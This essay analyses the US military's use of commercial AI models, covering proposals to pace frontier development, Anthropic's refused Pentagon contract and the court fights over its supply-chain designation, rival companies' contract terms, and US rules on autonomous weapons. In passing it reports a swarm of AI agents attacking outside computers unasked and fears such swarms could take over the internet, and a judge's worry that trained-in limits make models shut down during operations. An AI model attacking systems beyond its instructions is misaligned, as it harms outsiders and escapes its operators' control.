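These arguments concern weapons, so they give no reason to stop a clerk from drafting memos with Gemini. Some critics object more broadly to the military's use of commercial models. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, made this case in *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker. They argue that policymakers have worried about whether AI might help someone build a biological weapon and neglected how armies already use it for surveillance and finding targets. Commercial models contain personal data that can serve those purposes, and they give adversaries new ways to attack the military systems that include them. The three conclude that it may be necessary to keep both military systems and personal data separate from commercial models.

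This is partly a security argument, and a Pentagon official with no moral objection to AI in war could accept much of it. Building separate military models could address the security concern, but it would not satisfy people who object to the targeting itself.

Employees who object often have the simpler reason that they don't want to help kill people. The Google staff who protested against Project Maven in 2018 wrote that the company "should not be in the business of war". In 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed a letter asking it to drop its military contracts. Some employees hope to deny armed forces scarce skills, which is less likely to work if another company will take the contract. But those who don't want to help kill people can object even if a competitor will step in, just as a doctor can refuse to assist at an execution without believing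 that her refusal will prevent it.

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the premise that democracies must arm themselves. It calls Amodei's reasoning strange because he concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their own government's AI, and American weapons would not obviously help them. That is a good point about repression inside China, but it does not address his fear of conquest. To answer that fear, people who want democracies to abstain could argue that the danger is exaggerated, that arming provokes it, or that some things are wrong even in self-defence. Each of these is a substantial claim.

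### Calls for states to pace development

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, summarises the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that governments should build the option to "pace" it, meaning to control its speed by international agreement. The signatories wanted the US government to gain the ability to slow this automation, which is a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. The institute recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify them.

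Amodei (2026) followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had become convinced that AI progress was speeding up because AI increasingly builds its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet. He thought slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it allowed an extra year or two for safety work.

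He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it does what it promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

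The third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The third level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles.

The letter and the essay are mainly about AI development. The letter's three claims all concern automated research, so it does not cover an army that picks targets with today's models. Amodei's first two steps apply to how companies build and test models. The ban on biological weapons is a clear exception, because states could write it to bind their own armed forces as well as terrorists. An evaluator inside Anthropic would learn little about military use, since the company cannot read the military's prompts.

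Pacing could still affect armed forces indirectly. Hegseth wants the latest models within 30 days of their public release, so delaying a release would also delay delivery to the military. But officers could keep finding new uses for the models they already have, even if nobody trained a better one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first.

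### Disputes over how to pace

David Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, objects to companies supervising themselves. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the commercial race to the bottom. But Amodei compares embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This was a strong objection to the September commitment, but it is weaker against the law Amodei proposed in November if Congress includes penalties.

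The sharper dispute is about China. Amodei wants democracies to slow down while keeping their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He would do this partly by denying China advanced chips. In June he also proposed a coalition of democracies that would jointly secure enough AI-powered drones and classified computing power. To Beijing this must look more like a plan to win more safely than an offer of mutual restraint. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the September essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American hegemony.

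In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci suggests that negotiators talk about what both sides stand to lose. The language of Amodei's essay, which includes calling China "militarily existential", makes that harder. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an article from the Toda Peace Institute, which studies conflict, argues that a closed group of states cannot contain an engineered disease or an AI system out of control, because either would harm members and non-members alike. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join the coalition, but that could take a long time.

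The New Indian Express uses a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to explain what would have to change. In the model, whether a leader and a laggard pause or race depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. For some values both pause, and for others both race. For values in between, both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up.

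The newspaper thinks Amodei's plan assumes the last of these cases. In the model, the sprint ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't change that view. This suggests that sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing deserves more attention than it gets. But the model is too simple to show how Chinese leaders weigh the risk.

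Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would go much further than Amodei. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is far too short for a domestic slowdown to provide them. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The disagreement is largely about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe. If a year or two is enough, the existing lead might be sufficient, but if it takes longer, some agreement with China looks unavoidable.

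Any such agreement needs verification. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would require laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to check that the others have stopped. Satellites could count the missiles that SALT capped, but according to The New Indian Express, a data centre training a successor model looks the same from the outside as one answering questions about recipes.

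### Where the positions part, and the reply from inevitability

Suppose a company builds a drone swarm that, in thorough tests, tells fighters from civilians better than trained soldiers do. That would remove Amodei's objection about reliability. He could accept the swarm for defending Taiwan if courts and legislators kept some control over it, but he would still forbid its use at home. The Red Cross would oppose it if it targeted people. An engineer who rejects military work would refuse to build it however well it performed. People who want to pace AI development would not particularly object to it unless it required a more capable frontier model.

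The positions described here divide differently over Maven's target lists for Iran, the best-documented lethal use of a large model so far. Amodei's two limits allow the lists because people approve the strikes, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably allow them for the same reason. Slowing development would come too late to affect them. Only the positions of AI Now and the objecting employees clearly count against the lists.

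Those who think nobody can stop adoption can therefore argue that most proposals for restraint leave current use alone while it keeps growing. This is a stronger reply than saying that someone else will supply the models. On October 5, about three weeks after Amodei's September essay, Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered a trial of AI-aided tools for classifying and declassifying documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. If the trial meets its goals, the software will become the Pentagon's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. AI would then help determine what outsiders can learn about the military, including how it uses AI.

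Each position also faces an objection. Amodei's limit on autonomous weapons ends, by his own account, once the models are reliable, unless his worry about oversight gives him another reason to keep it. A treaty ban depends on software that a government can change in secret, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A leader who believes that has little reason to slow down to an agreed pace, and in the Leuven model a larger prize leaves less room for any agreement.

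These difficulties are serious, but they don't make the three positions equally futile. The surveillance limit needs only an act of Congress, not foreign consent or better models. The treaty and the agreed pace both need rivals to cooperate, so the reply is strongest against them. Even there, it shows only that one civilian, the current American president, doesn't want to slow down, not that cooperation is impossible.

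## Does a company's refusal change what the armed forces get?

Refusal by a company is the quickest kind of restraint because it requires neither an act of Congress nor an agreement with China. Three large American companies have tried it publicly: Google in 2018, Microsoft in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026. Each refusal could have changed whether a military use continued, when it happened, who supplied it or what rules governed it.

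Three cases are too few to support a general rule, and all three made the news. There is no trace when a company quietly decides not to bid, or when an official drops an idea because no good supplier wants it. The famous refusals may therefore understate what refusal achieves overall.

### Google and Project Maven

In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew its Maven contract with the Pentagon. A few days later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The contract ran until March 2019, so the Pentagon had about nine months to find another supplier.

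In June 2018 Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone footage with AI. The contract ended in March 2019, and those nine months seem to have given the Pentagon enough time to replace Google. Maven's algorithms were used in the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi seven months later, in October 2019. The project might have moved faster with Google's engineers, but there is no public sign that losing them left a serious gap.

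Google's exit may have had more effect on the rules. In the months after the protest, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, began drafting ethical principles for military AI. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, had previously chaired Google. The Pentagon adopted five principles in February 2020, including one that operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The protest was probably one reason for the principles, because officials wanted to win back engineers who distrusted them, but it is hard to say how much it mattered. The principles were too general to forbid any particular use.

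Google's restraint was partial from the start. In October 2018 it stopped competing for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. By December 2022 it was sharing a different contract, worth up to $9 billion, with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 it deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified the change by arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI. Ten months later its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil.

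Google's pledge therefore applied while large models had little military use, and lapsed soon after they began to have some. Nobody outside the company could enforce it.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had switched off some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

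Google had declined future work, but Microsoft withdrew a service that a military customer was already using. Microsoft could do this because the data sat in its own data centres. Anthropic cannot do the same, because the Pentagon and its contractors run Claude on systems that the company cannot reach. Even Microsoft learned of the problem from journalists. It said that it does not read customers' content and had relied on its own business records instead.

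The surveillance probably continued. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the August story and, citing unnamed sources, that it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Still, the unit had seven weeks between the story and the shut-off, which was plenty of time to copy its files, and storage is about the easiest computing service to buy elsewhere. There is no public evidence that the Israeli army changed its rules on surveillance, and Microsoft kept providing Israel with other services, including cybersecurity.

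The case is mainly about storage, not large models, and a company could withdraw a model in the same way only if it hosted the model itself. The customer was also foreign and had few ways to punish the company, whereas Anthropic was refusing its own government.

### Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon

The dispute began as a renegotiation. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, since March 2025. Its terms had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials did not treat those limits as a danger at the time. According to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret clearance while the limits were in force.

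In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon said Anthropic had to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. It kept the one on autonomous warfare because it considered Claude too unreliable, and the one on surveillance because it considered the law out of date. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged draft language by email. The emails stayed polite even as officials and the company began arguing in the press.

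Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies give priority to defence orders, to obtain Claude without restrictions.

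Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one implies that Anthropic is essential to national security and the other that it is a danger to it. They make more sense as bargaining, because both gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. Trump announced his ban on Anthropic across the federal government at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline expired. A little over an hour after that, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company. He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity" with it. Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth the power to impose that prohibition.

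The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. Anthropic received notices under two statutes on March 4, the same day Michael told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal. On March 5, the chief information officer ordered Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Refusing cost Anthropic far more than it had cost Google or Microsoft. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model on a civilian contract for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had a reason to make its estimates large, but the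 government did not rebut them.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to file two suits because Congress assigned challenges under one of the statutes to the D.C. Circuit. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the measures before her on March 26 and ruled for the company on August 27. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation on April 8. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's access to AI in wartime (quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

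| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, enacted in the 2011 defence bill | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, enacted in 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes, the law targets covert or hostile acts | No |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it reacted to a refused contract term |
| Did it show that milder measures were unavailable? | No | Yes |
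| Did skipping required steps matter? | Yes | No, the error was harmless |

Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national-security system. Judge Lin read this as a law about hidden attacks, such as malicious code. A supplier that openly states limits on how its product may be used does nearly the opposite. She also noted that the Pentagon could remove Claude through ordinary purchasing rules, with Anthropic's help.

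Section 4713 is wider, covering any person who might sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. In its later petition, Anthropic quotes the majority as reading "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, whether the law applies depends on what a supplier does to its product, regardless of motive.

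The appeals court majority treated Claude's training as a risk in itself. Judge Lin had found that Anthropic cannot interfere with a model once the military has deployed it, which ended the argument about remote sabotage. But Anthropic shapes Claude before delivery, and if it trains Claude to hold back in some situations, Claude may do so during an operation without anyone at the company intervening. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). He also thought the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that the company might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from doing authorised work, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

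Katsas is right that a developer can build a limit into a model and never need access to it again. But that argument applies to nearly every developer, because all the leading ones train their models to refuse some requests, and the government has conceded that Claude is no more opaque than its competitors. In a summary on Mondaq, lawyers warn contractors that ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual limits can now count as manipulation if they risk disrupting a government function.

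The majority could answer that Anthropic differed because it also had an unresolved dispute with the Pentagon over two uses. A developer in that position has a reason to train its model to avoid them. That narrows the ruling, but it also makes the contract dispute do most of the work, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on exactly this point. In her reading, the statute leaves out a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. (The Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition. That would make it hard to see why she dissented, so the summary has probably lost a "not".)

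The judges had shown their leanings at the hearing in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", while Henderson called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach.

A practical argument supports Henderson's position. Sabotage is dangerous because the buyer does not know what is wrong with the product, whereas a buyer who knows about a restriction can test for it, plan around it or choose a different product. Katsas could reply that officers who know the written limits may still be unable to predict how a model trained by people who believe in those limits will behave near them. That is a reasonable worry about any large model, and testing would show how serious it is in this one.

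The courts could disagree about motive because one statute says "adversary" and the other says "any person", but that difference does not explain their disagreement about retaliation, since the Constitution protects speech the same way under both. Judge Lin relied on Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The majority thought the Pentagon was responding to the refused term, not to what Amodei said about AI safety.

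The memo partly supports each side. Its complaints include press statements, but also terms stricter than the law, an alleged demand to approve operations, and an executive's questions during an operation. The timing supports Judge Lin's view. Hegseth first threatened the designation only after the quarrel became public, and carried it out the day after Amodei's statement. The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for about two years. But it had never before demanded their removal and been refused, so some of the change in its attitude may have come from the refusal itself.

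For now both rulings stand, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts but cannot bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. According to Mondaq, the ban applies contract by contract, so a company that uses Claude in an unrelated commercial office is not necessarily breaking it.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The administration replied on November 18 that the case raised no legal question of broad importance.

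Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court will probably rehear Anthropic's case, because since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. Three cases are few to base a prediction on, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20.

Even if Anthropic won its lawsuits completely, that would not put Claude back into Maven. Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, and Anthropic never claimed a right to be hired. Lawfare wrote before her ruling that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor." What the armed forces get depends more on how easily they can replace a company that refuses than on the lawsuits, which will determine how heavily the government may punish that company.

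### How far the Pentagon replaced Claude

On September 10, six months after the order to remove Anthropic, Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off the company's models. This is the best available measure of how far the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic, but it comes from the official in charge of the effort, and it is unclear how he counted the work. If he counted applications, a tool that summarises newspapers counts as much as Maven. The remaining tenth could easily be the hardest part, since organisations normally move their simple applications first.

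The Pentagon also became better at replacing suppliers. Officials say they have cut the time needed to approve a new AI company for classified networks from 18 months or more to under three months. The old figure is believable, given how long Anthropic's clearance took. The seven agreements of May 1 also gave the Pentagon alternatives to Claude on those networks. If these changes last, the next company to refuse will have much less bargaining power than Anthropic had. But faster approval is riskier if officials achieved it by testing less, and the public cannot check whether they did.

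The refusal caused almost no gap in supply. US forces used Claude in the opening of the Iran war, during the six-month phase-out. Amodei had offered to help with the move to another supplier. He could instead have tried to withdraw the model quickly, which might have changed the timing of its military use, but this would have put soldiers at risk and given his critics a good example of the private veto they feared. Anthropic acted more responsibly by helping with the handover, but it gave up most of its power to delay.

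It is much less clear whether the replacements are as good. Hegseth promised "a better and more patriotic service" three days after praising Claude's capabilities as exquisite. According to Judge Lin's order, Anthropic had received only positive feedback on Claude's performance from its government customers, outside the talks over usage limits. Reuters reported in March that military users were reluctant to give Claude up and some thought it better than the alternatives.

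The experience of the official who works much faster with Claude at home than on government systems is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the comparison doesn't separate the quality of the model from the limits of those systems. A fair test would give both models the same task on the same network, but the Pentagon has not published one. This gap is serious because a replacement that is slightly worse at noticing an outdated target file could get people killed, even if slightly worse memo drafting would take staff only a few extra minutes.

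The clearest example of the limits of substitution is Mythos, the Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills. According to April news reports noted in Judge Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. While one part of the department was removing Anthropic's products as a security risk, another was apparently installing its newest one, presumably because no competitor offered anything as good at the time. A supplier that is far enough ahead can evidently refuse some uses and still be wanted for others, but only while its lead lasts, which in this industry may be only months.

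### What the rivals agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It claimed to have kept similar red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no automated high-stakes decisions. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the deal's technical protections "safety theater".

The extracts that OpenAI published on February 28 allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. They bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so they add no new prohibition. The main rule, a 2023 Pentagon directive, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons.

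OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the limit by rewriting the directive. If a court agreed, the clause would provide some protection, because the Pentagon can easily change its internal policy. But the clause would still permit any autonomous weapon that the present directive permits, which Anthropic's clause would not.

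The surveillance term came closer to what Anthropic wanted. After users and employees protested, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language in early March that forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased personal data, one of Amodei's central worries. The words "intentional" and "deliberate" leave it unclear whether the ban covers Americans whose data an agency collects while looking for somebody else. Still, the language sets a real written limit that current law does not clearly contain.

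Tone may partly explain why the Pentagon accepted such a term from OpenAI days after it punished Anthropic for insisting on one. OpenAI presented its limits as a description of existing law, which let the Pentagon say that no company was dictating to it. Anthropic said it would hold to its limits even where the law allowed the use. Anthropic failed to keep the same rule in its own contract, but its refusal probably helped OpenAI get the amendment, because the publicity made a deal without protections embarrassing.

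OpenAI also kept some practical control. It said its models would run only in the cloud, it would operate its own safety filters, and cleared employees would stay involved. Cloud hosting matters most for weapons, because a drone that cannot count on a network connection cannot depend on a model in a data centre. But a cloud model can still choose a drone's targets before launch, so the arrangement makes one kind of autonomous weapon harder to build without ruling out others.

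Google reportedly accepted weaker terms. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that Google's classified agreement permits the use of its models for any lawful government purpose. The agreement says the parties do not intend the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also says Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it requires the company to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Google could cite the statement of intent if it objected later, but could enforce little of it.

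xAI, which SpaceX now owns, conceded the most. Press reports in February said that it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes, with no publicly known exceptions.

| | Mass surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Practical control by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (refused deal) | Forbidden | Forbidden | None once the military deploys the model |
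| OpenAI | Intentional surveillance forbidden | Forbidden where existing rules require human control | Cloud hosting, own filters, cleared staff |
| Google (as reported) | Not intended | Not intended without appropriate oversight | Must adjust filters on request |
| xAI (as reported) | Whatever the law allows | Whatever the law allows | None known |

One contract therefore kept a fairly strong limit on surveillance, while the limit on weapons survived mostly as a promise to follow existing rules. The Pentagon can also choose among these suppliers. If OpenAI's terms interfere with a project, an official can assign it to Grok instead, and the strictest contract then affects only which model is used.

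A joint refusal would have been harder to get around, and some staff at the rival companies seem to have understood this. The D.C. Circuit docket lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, while their employers were taking the classified work. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's two limits in February, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, rely on an open-weight model, or use the Defense Production Act against the whole industry. An agreement among competitors to refuse might break antitrust law, but each company could have decided independently to insist on the same limits.

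The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes that less likely. Anthropic warns in its petition that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The ruling also makes it safer for a company to refuse all military sales than to sell on conditions, as Anthropic did. If the Pentagon later rejects the conditions, it can designate the company a supply risk, while a company that never sells to the military has no contract to lose. Cautious developers may therefore avoid military sales from the start, and the Pentagon would then buy its models from the companies with the fewest objections.

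## Can democracies bind their own armed forces by law?

Most of the Pentagon's AI suppliers have agreed to nearly any lawful use of their models, so the law now sets most of the limits on what the military may do with them. These legal rules vary greatly in strength, because Congress wrote some of them and the Pentagon wrote others that it can rewrite or waive on its own. Newswav reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said at an Armed Services Committee hearing in early 2026 that there was "really no law" on the military's use of AI. That was an exaggeration, but only a slight one for autonomous weapons.

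### The law of war and weapons reviews

The law of armed conflict binds American forces whatever software they use. It limits whom they may attack and how much harm to civilians they may accept, but it contains no rule that a person must choose each target. An autonomous weapon that reliably distinguished soldiers from civilians could be lawful. A target list from Claude that an officer approved in ten seconds could also be lawful, unless in his haste he neglected feasible precautions.

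States that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must check whether using each new weapon would break the law. The United States has not joined, but Pentagon policy requires similar reviews. Lawyers review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its use. They consider whether soldiers could use it lawfully for its intended purpose, so soldiers could still use an approved weapon unlawfully.

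This procedure suits a missile better than a large model. A missile's design may stay the same for years, whereas Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of their release. An autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so an official has to judge whether a model update differs that much. Lawyers may also have less time. In a memo of September 28, Hegseth said they should finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days is probably enough to review a radio jammer, but it may not be enough for a weapon whose behaviour depends on a trained model.

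### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects its own. Both kinds must be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

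US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports, according to the *Defense Primer* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, but the weapon can then operate on its own (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The directive mainly imposes a procedure. Before formal development, an autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The officials must verify that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or consult the operator. They must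 also verify that it has undergone realistic testing, including against possible enemy countermeasures. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, runs an office that Hegseth has also told to remove barriers to AI.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior review, and neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. Michael's 90-second missile is therefore weak evidence against legal limits in general, because the existing rule already allows for many cases like it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for any other weapon in cases of urgent military need.

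The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or to software that is not a weapon, so it probably does not cover Maven's target lists. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it also does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in using armed drones.

Even for drones, the line between the categories can be hard to draw. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation last seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then hunts for them one by one, it is unclear whether the operator or the swarm selected those targets.

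A change in policy alone can also change a weapon's category. Just Security describes drones made by Anduril, an American arms company, that can carry out a whole mission on their own, although operators reportedly still make the final decision to attack.

Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 revision clarified the approval process without imposing major new limits. That text remained in force through 2025. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed on September 3, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

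### How far the executive can change the rules alone

Trump's memorandum also replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to take people out of decisions critical to the use of nuclear weapons. The president needed only to sign a memorandum to remove this ban, though new guidance may restore it.

The new memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. As Nguyen and Horowitz note for the Council on Foreign Relations, it puts responsibility for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. It provides for a classified annex and gives nobody a right to sue if an agency ignores it.

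Military rules on AI can change without public notice. In April 2026, commanders approved a revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text, which is neither classified nor public, and NDTV republished its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The text describes a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against relying too much on AI and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

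A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may well be true today, but it is stricter than the directive requires, so the Pentagon could abandon this standard without breaking its own rule.

| Rule | Who can change it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | States, by treaty and practice | Whether a person must choose each target |
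| Surveillance statutes | Congress | Most purchases of personal data |
| Defence authorisation acts | Congress | Most uses of AI, since the acts mainly require reports |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | How agencies apply it, partly in a classified annex |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Cyber weapons, decision support and waivers |
| Targeting doctrine | The Pentagon | The ethical guidelines it calls for |

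The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29 does little to fill these gaps. It is voluntary, and none of the terms that the Associated Press and others reported limits what armed forces may do with a model. Those terms (internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee) concern how companies govern themselves.

### Surveillance and purchased data

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, has said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. Whether he is right depends on what counts as surveillance. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order to wiretap people inside the country. Both protect people best when the government intercepts information or compels a company to hand it over.

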